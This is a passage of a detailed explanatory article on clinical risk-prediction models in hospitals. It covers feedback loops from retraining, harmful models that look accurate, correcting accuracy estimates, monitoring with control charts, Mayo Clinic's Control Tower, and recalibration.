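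In the example, the threshold makes the response all or nothing, so the scores alternate. Suppose instead that staff do more for patients with higher scores, so that h(s) = 0.30 − s/3. Starting from 30%, successive refits give 20%, 23.3%, 22.2% and eventually 22.5%. At that point the model correctly predicts outcomes for patients whose care is based on its prediction. It would pass any calibration test, but 225 of every 1,000 such patients have an emergency, compared with 200 under the original model.

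Liley and colleagues assume that each refit is perfect and uses only the latest data, so the problem doesn't come from small samples or poor statistics. They also show that a better method of fitting can make a model appear less accurate in use, which could lead a hospital to reject an improvement.

Retraining can also have the opposite effect and increase false alarms. If a false sepsis alert leads clinicians to order the cultures and antibiotics that help define sepsis, the patient enters the training data as a true case, and the next model flags more patients like that one. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) found that a model's false positive rate rises when clinicians rely too heavily on it and it later trains on the resulting data, according to *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026).

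Akhil Vaid and colleagues at Mount Sinai simulated retraining with data from 130,000 critical care admissions in two health systems. HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* (2023) reports that a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after retraining. One likely reason is that very sick patients saved by treatment had the same label as patients who were never in danger, which made the two groups harder to distinguish. The simulated admissions came from real records, but the researchers chose how often doctors followed the model and how well the treatment worked, so the range illustrates possible losses but doesn't predict the loss at a particular hospital.

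### Models that affect one another

Most large hospitals run several models, and each can change the outcomes the others predict. Vaid and colleagues also simulated this with models for kidney injury and death. I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that models could impair one another's performance as well as their own.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 patients with worsening kidney function die, and that a new kidney alert lowers this to 14. A mortality model trained before the alert began will now overestimate these patients' risk, even though nobody has changed the model or acted on its scores. A model trained after the alert begins will correctly predict a risk of 14%, but its accuracy will depend on the alert, which is not one of its inputs. If the hospital later switches the alert off, deaths will return to 20 per 100 while the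 newer model still predicts 14.

A team that looks after only one model could easily miss the cause. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems track which patients were affected by a model's predictions. This means storing every alert from every model, with the treatment that followed, in a form the next developer can use. Nobody can tell which outcomes need correcting without these records, although the records would not correct the outcomes themselves.

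### Harmful models that look accurate

The opposite error is more dangerous. If a model predicts that a patient will do badly and doctors therefore treat her less, she may do badly for lack of treatment, and the prediction will look correct.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so these patients don't get it, and they die. The refitted model then predicts a 0% chance of survival for such patients. If ECMO later improves enough to save them, the hospital's records won't show it, because these patients never receive the treatment.

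Some patients in this position would have died with or without treatment. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* counts their cases as self-fulfilling too, because the prediction shaped how they died. These patients suffer no extra harm, but their cases prevent doctors from learning which patients they could have saved.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues use a cancer example to show that the harm a model causes can raise its AUROC. Because palliative radiotherapy has side effects, a hospital wants to give it to fewer patients. It reserves the treatment for those with the longest predicted survival, who are the patients with slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients who would benefit most. The following numbers are invented.

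| Alive after six months | Everyone gets radiotherapy | Only slow-growing tumors get it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 patients with slow-growing tumors | 60 | 60 |
| 100 patients with fast-growing tumors | 40 | 20 |
| Model's AUROC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die, and the AUROC rises because the two groups now differ more. A committee that looked only at accuracy would wrongly conclude that the launch had gone well.

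The formal result of van Amsterdam and colleagues characterizes when this can happen, under these assumptions:

- The treatment, the outcome and the one patient characteristic that the model uses each have only two values.
- Before launch, doctors treated either everyone or no one.
- After launch, they treat only patients whose predicted outcome is above a threshold, which includes one of the two groups but not the other.
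- The mix of patients stays the same.

Only one group's treatment changes, so only that group's outcomes can change. The AUROC rises if the gap in outcomes between the groups widens and falls if it narrows. Whether a wider gap is good depends on which group's treatment changed.

| Who gets treatment after launch | Who got it before | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a poor predicted outcome | No one | Harm | Benefit |
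| Patients with a poor predicted outcome | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |

A new deterioration alert belongs in the first row, and radiotherapy in the third. The table applies however accurate the model was before launch, so a hospital can validate a model successfully and still end up with a harmful policy. In numerical experiments, the AUROC of a harmful model sometimes rose by more than 0.1, even though the treatment effects were not unusually strong.

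The assumptions limit how far a hospital can rely on the table. In practice, some patients were already getting the treatment before the model launched, and the AUROC can change because of a new laboratory test or a different mix of patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues see the table as a way to work out afterward whether a model did harm when nobody evaluated it properly. They don't recommend it for evaluating new models, and prefer trials that randomize caregivers to have the model or not.

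They also prove that if a model is well calibrated on past data and remains so after launch, using it has not changed the outcome it predicts. Either doctors treat patients as they did before, or they changed treatment only where it has no effect on that outcome. In the earlier example, flagged patients with a predicted risk of 30% would still have emergencies 30% of the time, so the visits would not be preventing any. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. This is slightly overstated, because a model that helps doctors stop a burdensome treatment that wasn't prolonging anyone's life would benefit patients and still stay calibrated. But for an alert meant to prevent emergencies, stable calibration is a reason to check whether anyone is acting on the alert.

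### Estimating accuracy as if nobody had acted

To judge a model that staff are using, a hospital needs to know what would have happened to flagged patients without the flag, and every way of finding out has drawbacks.

| Method | What it requires | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring only untreated patients | Existing records | Untreated patients are usually less sick |
| Modeling outcomes without treatment | A good estimate of what the treatment does | Unrecorded differences between patients distort it |
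| Comparing patients just above and below the threshold | A strict threshold | It covers only patients near the threshold |
| Pausing the response | A period with no program | Every patient loses the benefit |
| Withholding some alerts at random | Flagged patients whose alerts staff can't see | Those patients lose the benefit |

Evaluating the model only on untreated patients is the easiest option, but it can be worse than no correction. Suppose staff in the example treat the 600 flagged patients who look sickest, 240 of whom would have had an emergency without treatment. The 400 untreated patients have 60 emergencies, so the PPV among them is 15%, which is further from the true 30% than the uncorrected 20%. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes a milder version, in which a model gives less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This has the same weakness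 if those decisions depended on how sick the patient was.

A standard way to correct for the effect of treatment on outcomes is to give extra weight to untreated patients who resemble the treated ones. This works only if there are such patients. In *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) point out that hospitals often treat everyone above a fixed risk threshold, which leaves no untreated high-risk patients to weight.

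Adding treatment as a model input doesn't solve the problem either. Doctors are more likely to treat sicker patients, so an ordinary model tends to learn that treatment goes with higher risk. Ansari and colleagues warn that this can widen the gap between predictions and outcomes.

#### Correcting the figures

Ansari and colleagues instead correct the accuracy figures afterward, using an estimate of how much the alert changed the overall event rate. For PPV, the correction is

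PPV without treatment = observed PPV − (change in event rate due to the alert) / (share of patients flagged).

In the example, the alert lowered the event rate by 100 in 10,000, or 1 percentage point, and the model flagged 10% of patients. The corrected PPV is 0.20 + 0.01 / 0.10 = 0.30, which is the true value. Similar formulas correct sensitivity and specificity. The share of unflagged patients who have no event needs no correction, as long as the alert is the only way the model affects care.

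The hospital can't observe the 1-point change, so it has to estimate it from the increase in the share of patients treated after launch and the treatment's effect. Suppose 5% of patients got the treatment before launch and 10% after, and the treatment lowers a patient's risk by 20 percentage points. The change is then 0.20 × 0.05, or 1 point. If doctors used information that isn't in the record to choose the sickest patients for treatment, an analysis of past data might put the benefit at only 10 points, and the corrected PPV would be 25%.

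In the simulations, the corrected figures stayed close to the true ones, even when another new test also led doctors to treat more patients. But the method handles only one prediction per patient or hospital stay, whereas many sepsis models issue one every few minutes. It also assumes that staff respond only to alerts, which would not be true if the score were shown in the patient list, where a nurse can react to any value.

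#### Predicting risk with and without treatment

Developers can avoid some of these problems by building models that predict what would happen under each treatment option. A doctor would see, for example, a 30% risk without a visit and 20% with one. Balcarcel and colleagues favor this approach but note that it works best with data from randomized trials. They add that analyses of ordinary records need strong assumptions about why patients got the treatment they did.

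Repeating predictions over time adds a difficulty, which Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined for heart disease prevention in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*. If a patient's systolic blood pressure falls from 140 to 130 after she starts a drug, a model that uses the new reading and also subtracts the drug's known benefit counts that benefit twice. One of their solutions is to keep using the blood pressure from before treatment. They applied their models to the records of 4 million people in Britain, and the best version's predictions differed from observed risks by about 0.1 percentage points on average.

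The setting here is primary care, where years can pass between predictions. Sperrin and colleagues' method assumes that a patient's untreated blood pressure would not have changed without the drug. In a hospital, an untreated reading from this morning may be a poor guide to what the patient's blood pressure would be tonight without the drug, so the method would need further work before a ward could use it.

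#### Using patients near the threshold

Stanford measured the benefit of its alert by comparing patients just above and just below the threshold. The same comparison can also help assess the model's accuracy. If 20% of patients just above the threshold have an event and the alert lowers their risk by 10 percentage points, about 30% would have had an event without the alert.

Retraining complicates the method because each patient's outcome can change the model and therefore the scores of later patients. Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025) address this in *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction*. They calculate the score each patient would have had under the other versions of the model and threshold, then compare patients whose full sets of scores are similar. In a simulated program whose threshold rose from 10% to about 18%, they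 estimated that a referral raised attendance by 24.0 percentage points, close to the true 24.7. A hospital using this approach must keep every past version of its model in working order.

#### Getting more from a randomized trial

Patients whose alerts or treatment a hospital withholds at random show the model's accuracy without any correction, since chance alone decides who they are. The drawback is that there may be few of them. Chen and colleagues found a way to use the treated patients as well:

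1. In the untreated group, estimate how likely each kind of patient is to have the event.
2. Apply these estimates to the treated patients. One with an untreated risk of 30% counts as 0.3 of a patient with the event and 0.7 of a patient without it.
3. Make a second estimate from the treated patients' actual outcomes, adjusted for the estimated effect of treatment on each kind of patient.
4. Average the two, and combine the result with the AUROC from the untreated group.

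They tested the method on a trial at the University of Michigan, which randomly assigned 1,518 discharged patients to get a check-in phone call or not. The hospital wanted to know whether Epic's readmission model was better than LACE, the simple index it already used. With the untreated group alone, the analysis needed more than 1,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting Epic's advantage, while the new method needed about 200.

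Needing a fifth as many patients would make such trials much easier to run, but detecting a difference with fewer patients does not prove that an estimate is right. The simplest way of combining the groups, which Chen and colleagues show to be biased, needed only about 500 patients and so beat the standard analysis too. The first of the two estimates also replaces real outcomes with another model's predictions, so it could favor whichever score most resembles that model. The tests on simulated data are better evidence because the true accuracy is known. In those tests, the method usually had smaller errors than using the untreated group alone.

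### Testing whether predictions change outcomes

All these corrections matter only if acting on the predictions changes the outcome. Gower-Winter and Krempl propose testing this directly, before anyone trains a model, by assigning predictions at random and comparing what happens. If p₀ and p₁ are the event rates with the two predictions, the number of patients they calculate for each group is

N = 3.84 × [2(p₀ + p₁) − (p₀ + p₁)²] / [2(p₀ − p₁)²].

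For event rates of 30% and 20%, the formula gives an N of 144 patients per group. This is probably too few for a hospital, because the test would miss a real difference of that size about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about 290 patients per group. If the rates were 16% and 15%, even a 50% chance of detecting the difference would take about 10,000 patients per group. A hospital could then fail to detect an effect large enough to matter over several years.

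Random predictions are also hard to justify at the bedside, because half of the healthiest patients would get a false warning and half of the sickest would appear safe. A hospital can answer nearly the same question with less risk by using the model to flag patients and randomizing only whether staff see the alert.

### When withholding an alert is ethical

Withholding an alert from some patients is easy to defend before the alert has shown any benefit, because nobody knows whether those patients are losing anything. In the kidney injury trial, patients at two hospitals died more often with the alert than without it. A hospital that gives an untested alert to everyone is also experimenting, but it has no comparison group to show whether the alert helps or harms.

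Hiding some alerts becomes harder to justify once the alert is part of normal care. Ansari and colleagues object that patients without it may then be at risk or receive less than their fair share of staff time. If staff have come to treat the absence of an alert as reassurance, hiding a patient's alert could also leave her worse off than if the model had never existed, and her outcome would no longer show what happens without the model. Staff should therefore know that the system hides some alerts, even though they can't know which.

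Whether hiding flags is justified depends on what the hospital will do with the result. In the example, hiding 100 of the 1,000 flags at random would lead to about 10 extra emergencies. The hospital would estimate the untreated risk at 30%, with a margin of error of 9 percentage points, just enough to rule out 20%. Mistakenly retraining the model would bring back 100 emergencies. Ten extra emergencies may be acceptable to avoid that mistake if the hospital is about to retrain the model and has no other way to check it. They would be much harder to justify every year just to keep the accuracy figures up to date.

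Randomizing has fewer drawbacks when staff can't reach everyone anyway. If a team has time for four of the six patients flagged each day, two will miss out however the team chooses. Drawing lots among patients with similar scores would leave the team's workload unchanged and be at least as fair as visiting whoever was flagged first. In the Michigan trial, random assignment also let the staff who made the phone calls keep working, whereas a pause would have left them idle or in need of other duties.

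The Michigan review board classed that trial as quality improvement because it randomized a service the hospital already provided, so the hospital did not need patients' consent. That argument is reasonable for a phone call after discharge, but it could also apply to an established sepsis alert, where a missed warning can kill. For such an alert, a review board should also consider how much harm withholding it could do. The hospital could limit that harm by always showing alerts above a very high score, keeping every other way of calling for help, and deciding in advance how many extra adverse events would end the trial.

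## Monitoring a model in use

Measuring a model's accuracy reliably can take months or years, but a model can break overnight. A hospital therefore needs some checks that give results within minutes and others that gather evidence slowly.

Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, describe the framework that Stanford Health Care now uses. It has three parts:

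- *System integrity*: whether the software is running without errors, and whether changes elsewhere in the hospital's computer systems have affected it.
- *Performance*: whether the system stays accurate as medical practice and the data change.
- *Impact*: whether it still benefits clinicians and patients.

Each system's monitoring plan specifies what to measure, when to review the measurements, who must act if they change, and what that person should do. This links the measurements to decisions about whether to update, modify or retire the system.

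Keyes and colleagues also describe two obstacles to monitoring. Some health systems can't spare the money and effort it requires, and departments often have conflicting priorities and definitions of success. For example, a drop in alerts might please a nursing director but worry the sepsis committee.

### A plan for the example hospital

The plan below organizes the same monitoring into six layers for the example hospital, which has 10,000 admissions and about 1,150 flagged patients a year. The limits are illustrative.

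| Layer | Measure | How often | Owner | Limit | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the system running? | Scores issued in the latest cycle | Every 15 minutes, automatically | IT staff on call | Two missed cycles | Restart the software and tell the wards that scores are out of date |
| Are inputs arriving and plausible? | Missing values and average value of each input | Daily, automatically | Data analyst | No new values in a day, or twice the usual share missing | Look for renamed codes and recent upgrades |
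| Have the scores moved? | Number of flagged patients and spread of scores | Weekly | Data analyst | Fewer than 8 or more than 36 flags | Check the inputs and patient mix, then read some flagged charts |
| Are alerts delivered and answered? | Arrival of a test alert, and share of real alerts answered within an hour | Test daily, share monthly | Response team's nurse manager | A lost test alert, or a 15-point fall in the share answered | Check the paging system and staff schedule, then ask the recipients |
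| Is accuracy holding? | PPV, missed cases and calibration | Monthly | Data scientist, with a physician | A control chart crosses its limit | Check the outcome labels and inputs before changing the model |
| Are patients benefiting or being harmed? | Time to antibiotics, unnecessary treatment, deaths among all admissions, incident reports | Quarterly, but incidents at once | Patient safety committee | A preset limit, or one serious incident linked to a score | Review the cases, and pause the alerts if they are likely to be causing harm |

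The weekly limits of 8 and 36 flags are three standard deviations below and above the usual count of about 22. If flags arrive at random, the standard deviation is √22, or about 4.7, and chance alone would rarely take the count outside the limits.

Similarly, a radiology team described in *State of the AI* uses software that emails IT staff about technical failures as they occur. The team also reviews usage, failures and drift every week to find trends that daily checks would miss.

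A long list of measures is hard to maintain. At the University of California San Francisco, panelists rate possible measures, and only those that score at least 7 for importance and 5 for feasibility go forward, according to the university's *IMPACC Monitoring*.

### Mayo Clinic's Control Tower

*Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes two years of monitoring Control Tower, a model that estimates which inpatients at two Mayo Clinic hospitals in Minnesota need palliative care. The model has 126 inputs and runs about 80,000 times a day.

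Four members of the data science team took monthly turns checking a dashboard every Monday and Thursday. The Monday check caught problems from the weekend, and the Thursday check left time to fix new ones before the next weekend. Each check took five to ten minutes if nothing was wrong. The model's developer was not part of the rotation because their job was to retrain the model when necessary.

The dashboard compares the past two weeks of predictions and inputs with the training data. It also shows the number of predictions each day and the share of missing values since launch. It ranks the inputs by their importance to the model, so the team can investigate shifts in the most important ones first.

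Most of the faults were in the technology surrounding the model. A database that supplied the model stopped responding every night while it updated, and in January 2022 a delayed update caused errors in the morning's scores. Another time, a server rebooted on a schedule that nobody had shared with the team. In November 2022, a change in how diagnosis codes were stored broke one of the model's queries.

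One fault appeared on the dashboard as a gradual fall in troponin tests, because the model's software didn't recognize a new laboratory code. The team fixed it by linking the new code to the existing input. Retraining would have been the wrong response, since it might have adapted the model to missing troponin results.

The team used four colors to show clinicians the model's status. Blue meant normal operation, and green meant a minor change to the display. Yellow meant a possible problem, such as day-old scores, and clinicians could decide whether to use the scores. Red meant clinicians should not use the tool, for example because an input was missing entirely.

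#### Obstacles at Mayo

The team had planned to collect outcomes, but this required a separate data pipeline, which they never built because of other work. Control Tower's monitors could therefore detect whether its predictions had changed, but not whether they were still accurate.

The team had also planned to update a patient's score whenever a new laboratory result arrived, but these updates overloaded the hospital's computers. The model now runs every four hours, so some scores are out of date. During the pandemic, Mayo furloughed IT staff, and repairs that normally took a day took up to a week.

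It was also hard to agree on how much change should prompt action. Faust and colleagues note that one person might ignore a 5% shift in an input that another would want to fix immediately. Team members emailed one another about shifts they noticed and decided together whether to act.

Faust and colleagues conclude that the model's predictions were stable. They report that the average predicted probability rose by 0.005% a day, which they call functionally small. If this is a relative increase, the average grew by less than 4% of its original value over two years. If it means percentage points, the average rose by nearly 4 points, which is a lot for a model whose predictions cluster near zero. Without outcome data, the team couldn't tell whether a rise reflected sicker patients or a less accurate model.

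### How long a decline takes to detect

Even a hospital that collects outcomes will be slow to detect a moderate decline. Suppose the example hospital's PPV falls from 16% to 12%. For an 80% chance of detecting this with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of flagged patients it needs is

[1.96 × √(0.16 × 0.84) + 0.84 × √(0.12 × 0.88)]² / (0.16 − 0.12)² ≈ 615.

At about three flags a day, that takes more than six months.

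The calculation also assumes that the hospital knows the original PPV was exactly 16%. If it has to estimate the PPV before and after the decline from its own patients, it needs about 1,180 flagged patients from each period, or roughly a year of data for each. A silent run of 4.4 months would have produced only about 420 flagged patients. With a baseline that small, the chance of detecting the decline would never rise much above 60%, however long the hospital collected data afterward.

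A larger failure, such as a drop from 16% to 4%, would show up sooner, after about 55 flagged patients, or less than three weeks. Checking the inputs could reveal the cause much faster. If the model normally receives 30 new lactate results a day, a day with none almost certainly means something has broken.

Early warning therefore has to come mainly from checks on the software, inputs, scores and alerts, which don't require knowing which patients had sepsis. Hospitals still need to check accuracy, because a new treatment can make predictions wrong without changing any input. But a hospital that checks only accuracy may use a faulty model for half a year when it could have found the fault on the first day.

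### Control charts and false alarms

A control chart plots a measure over time, with limits that it should rarely cross by chance. The simplest type usually sets the limits three standard deviations from the normal value. With about 96 flagged patients a month and a PPV of 16%, the limits are

0.16 ± 3 × √(0.16 × 0.84 / 96) = 0.16 ± 0.11,

or 5% to 27%. A month with a PPV of 12% would look normal. If the true PPV fell to 12% and stayed there, fewer than one month in a hundred would fall below the lower limit.

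A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is better at detecting small, lasting changes because it adds up the evidence from successive patients. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* gives the method for a yes-or-no outcome, which hospitals often use to monitor surgeons. Each result adds or subtracts points according to whether it is more likely at the normal rate or the worse one. For the example hospital, the points are

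- log(0.88 / 0.84) = +0.047 for a false flag
- log(0.12 / 0.16) = −0.288 for a correct flag.

The hospital can therefore keep a running total, adding 1 point for each false flag and subtracting about 6 for each correct one, without letting the total fall below zero. The total keeps dropping back toward zero when the PPV is 16%, but tends to climb until it reaches the limit when the PPV is 12%.

The choice of limit trades speed against false alarms:

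| Limit | Average time to a false alarm if PPV stays at 16% | Average time to detect a fall to 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 53 points | 1 year | 2.5 months (about 240 flags) |
| 75 points | 3 years | 4 months (about 370 flags) |

These are averages, so some declines would take much longer to detect. The chart usually detects a decline sooner than the test with 615 patients because it can signal one as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

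*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* simulated a clinic that received 100 X-rays a day. The share of unusual images rose from at most 1% in the first month to between 2% and 4% in the second. The CUSUM chart detected the change on the first day of the second month, but a three-standard-deviation chart of daily averages didn't clearly show it. Real changes in hospital data are rarely this abrupt.

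Both types of chart need a good baseline. *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts* warns that limits based on too little data can cause too many false alarms. It cites a recommendation of at least 200 baseline observations for charts of counts, or nearly seven months of daily flag counts and almost four years of weekly ones. The paper describes baselines this large as impractical and discusses methods that work with smaller ones.

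Repeated testing also produces false alarms. If a hospital tests each month's PPV separately at the 5% level, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²). Mayo's dashboard turned an input red if it differed significantly from the training data at the 5% level. With 126 inputs, about six would turn red by chance at every check even if nothing had changed. The team could use the importance rankings to decide which to investigate, but analysts may start to ignore the warnings, as nurses do with alerts.

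### Late and missing outcomes

A sepsis label may not be available until laboratory results return or someone reviews the chart. If the hospital calculates accuracy before then, a sound model can appear to be failing. For example, if a fifth of the sepsis cases among flagged patients have no label when the analyst prepares the monthly report, and the report counts them as false alarms, a PPV of 16% will appear as 13%. The hospital can avoid this by waiting a fixed time after each discharge before including the patient in the calculation.

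If a hospital never learns patients' outcomes, it can monitor only the model's predictions. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes this as comparing the distribution of current predictions with an earlier one, which is what Mayo did. If the hospital has outcomes, it can instead check whether accuracy has fallen more than a preset amount below its original level. Accuracy may fall because treatment succeeded, so the hospital should check what staff did for the flagged patients before concluding that the model has got worse.

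#### Reading a sample of charts

Clinicians can supply missing labels by reading charts, but the charts need to be chosen carefully. At the example hospital, 120 of the 8,850 unflagged patients have sepsis, so 100 of their charts picked at random would contain only one or two missed cases.

A targeted sample of unflagged patients finds more missed cases than a random one. Suppose 600 of the unflagged patients died, went to intensive care or received intravenous antibiotics, and 90 of the 120 missed cases were among them. A review of 100 of these 600 charts would find about 15 cases, which suggests a total of about 90 in this group.

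The hospital also needs to review a random sample of the other 8,250 patients, because some may have had an infection that nobody suspected. A review of 100 of their charts would probably find no cases, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, or nearly 250 missed cases.

Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, recommend using both types of sample and analyzing them separately. They discuss AI systems that grade clinical text, but the reasoning also applies to risk scores. They also say that reviewers should not know the AI's output, citing a study in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms. A clinician looking for missed sepsis should therefore not see the patient's risk score.

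### Monitoring small groups of patients

PPV can fall in one group while the overall PPV stays stable. If a group accounts for 15% of flagged patients, the hospital would need more than three and a half years to collect 615 flags from it. If a group accounts for 5%, the hospital would need almost 11 years and would probably have replaced the model by then.

Testing many groups makes this worse. With ten groups and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. A stricter test that lowers that chance to about 5% would need around 1,060 flagged patients per group.

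For some groups, the hospital will therefore never have enough data to judge the model, and it shouldn't assume that the model works for them because it found no significant decline. With a year of data on a group that has 15% of the flags, it could reliably detect a fall in PPV from 16% only if PPV dropped to about 9% or lower. Reporting each group's estimate with its margin of error would make this uncertainty clear. Hospitals that use the same model could also pool their data, though differences between sites might hide a local problem.

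Some checks work even in small groups. If a new device records one ward's oxygen readings in a field the model can't read, a check for missing values will detect the problem long before a check of outcomes does. Staff reports can also help, but only if someone collects them. For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 people who work on AI in health care. One described how several nurses might each notice, months apart, that a tool had failed a patient from the same small group, and dismiss it as a one-off. A shared log would let the safety committee connect these cases and review the charts of similar patients.

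### Checking for benefit and harm

A single hospital has too few sepsis deaths to judge quickly whether an alert still helps. It can instead track care, such as how long septic patients wait for antibiotics and how many flagged patients without sepsis receive them. An increase in either may mean the alert is doing less good or more harm.

Another option is to keep repeating Stanford's comparison of patients near the alert threshold to see whether the benefit lasts. Stanford's *Predictive AI Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026) announces a talk on this approach by the researcher Robert Gallo. But the original comparison covered nearly two years and had a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. A yearly update, with half as much data, would have a margin of about 14 points, too wide to confirm a benefit of 10 points.

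Individual cases can reveal problems that averages don't. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes reviewing AI failures and near misses the way surgeons review deaths and complications, by reconstructing each case without blame and looking for causes in the system. Reviewers need the model's version, inputs and output, and what the clinician saw on the screen, which ordinary incident reports often leave out. A case review can't show how often a problem occurs, but one case may be enough to expose an unsafe protocol, such as one that requires fluids for every flagged patient.

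### Statistical rigor and limited staff

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that hospitals should replace informal checks with formal tests whose error rates they know in advance. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after launch. Their approach tests whether the data have changed, then tests whether accuracy has fallen more than is tolerable, and then identifies which patients are affected.

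This approach is strong because the hospital decides what counts as a problem before it sees the results. Mayo's team had to discuss each shift as it appeared, and a group under pressure could easily persuade itself to wait. Known error rates also help prevent false alarms when a hospital monitors many measures at once.

The tests still need outcomes, and allowing a tolerable margin increases how many they need. Suppose the example hospital will accept a PPV of 14% and wants a one-sided test at the 5% level to show that the PPV has fallen below that. If the true PPV is 12%, the hospital needs about 1,780 flagged patients, or a year and a half of data, for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that outcome labels are scarce, and suggest using substitute labels or choosing the most informative charts to review. Substitute labels can introduce errors. The method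 also treats the patients within each period as independent, which may not hold if the same patient returns several times or flu season changes who comes in.

The practical objection to monitoring is that most hospitals don't have the staff for it. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement reports that most organizations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews instead of automated dashboards. One person interviewed by Owens and colleagues recalled a laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months before a researcher happened to notice. Among the other interviewees, machine learning researchers said that monitoring was not their job, and a computer scientist said that IT departments were too busy "keeping the lights on". Junior engineers who learned to maintain the models often left for better-paid jobs.

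Owens and colleagues found no well-resourced, structured monitoring plan among their interviewees. Their sample was small and came partly from personal contacts, and Mayo's experience shows that some hospitals do monitor models systematically. Surveys suggest that monitoring is more common, but their figures depend on the question asked. According to the American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025), 79% of hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024 monitored it after launch. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* puts the figure for the same year at 58%, apparently because it counts only hospitals that monitored all or most of their models. A federal brief by ASTP (2025) also found that fewer hospitals evaluated most of their models than evaluated any. Neither percentage measures how thorough the monitoring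 was, since a hospital that checks a model once a year could reasonably report that it monitors it.

Routine checks take little time once the tools exist. Mayo's two checks a week add up to between 9 and 17 hours a year for one model. Building the dashboard, fixing faults, and obtaining outcomes take more time. Mayo took six months to build its dashboard, and reviewing 200 charts for outcomes would take 100 hours if a clinician needs half an hour per chart.

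A hospital with few staff could therefore automate the checks on the software, inputs and number of flags, and review a small sample of charts each year. This is compatible with the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's minimum, which is a fixed schedule, specified measures in a set format, and thresholds that trigger a formal review of whether to keep the tool. The hospital would still miss many moderate declines in accuracy. Hospitals in the same system could share an analyst and a dashboard, as Kaiser's hospitals share remote nurses, but each would still need someone on site who knows when the laboratory is about to change a code.

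## Updating or switching off a model, and who is responsible

When monitoring reveals a fault, the hospital can repair the model in several ways. It makes sense to consider smaller repairs first because they usually need less data and are easier to undo.

| Repair | What changes | Fault it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Fix an input | The data that reach the model | A renamed code, a late feed or a wrong unit |
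| Move the threshold | Which patients trigger an alert | Too many or too few alerts, while the model still ranks patients well |
| Shift the intercept | The level of all predicted risks | The event has become more or less common among similar patients |
| Rescale the scores | The spread of predicted risks as well as their level | High predictions are too high and low ones too low, or the reverse |
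| Refit | The weight on each input | The inputs now relate to the outcome differently |
| Replace | The inputs, the method or the outcome label | The model predicts the wrong thing or lacks information it needs |
| Withdraw | Whether staff see a score at all | Nobody can act usefully on the score, or it does harm that the hospital can't correct |

### Recalibration

Shifting the intercept and rescaling the scores are both forms of recalibration, and they use the same formula:

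logit(p_new) = a + b × logit(p_old)

Here logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the odds, p / (1 − p). The hospital estimates a and b by fitting a logistic regression to recent patients, with the logit of the old prediction as the only input. To shift only the intercept, it fixes b at 1 and estimates a.

In the earlier example, new hygiene rules halved the rate of sepsis in every risk band, but the model kept predicting twice as many cases as occurred. An intercept shift of a = −0.77 multiplies every patient's predicted odds by 0.46. Predictions of 1%, 6% and 26% become 0.5%, 2.9% and 14%, close to the true rates of 0.5%, 3% and 13%. With the alert threshold still at 5%, the hospital now flags 500 patients instead of 2,000, and the PPV rises from 5.5% to 13%. Sensitivity falls from 73% to 43% because patients in the middle band, whose risk is now about 3%, fall below the threshold the hospital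 chose for flagging.

Moving the threshold to about 10% on the old scale would flag the same 500 patients, so the two repairs are interchangeable for an alert. Shifting the intercept is better if clinicians see the predicted risk itself, because moving the threshold would leave that number twice as high as it should be.

The slope b matters when predictions are too extreme, as they often are if a model has learned peculiarities of its training patients. If the regression gives a = −0.4 and b = 0.7, a prediction of 2% becomes 4%, 10% becomes 13%, and 50% becomes 40%. As long as b is positive, patients keep their order and the AUROC stays the same, so recalibration can't fix poor ranking.

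A hospital can estimate an intercept from fairly few patients. With 110 sepsis cases, about as many as the example hospital would see in a 4.4-month silent run, it could estimate the change in the odds to within roughly 20%. Refitting takes much more data because the hospital has to estimate a weight for every input.

### Choosing the smallest sufficient update

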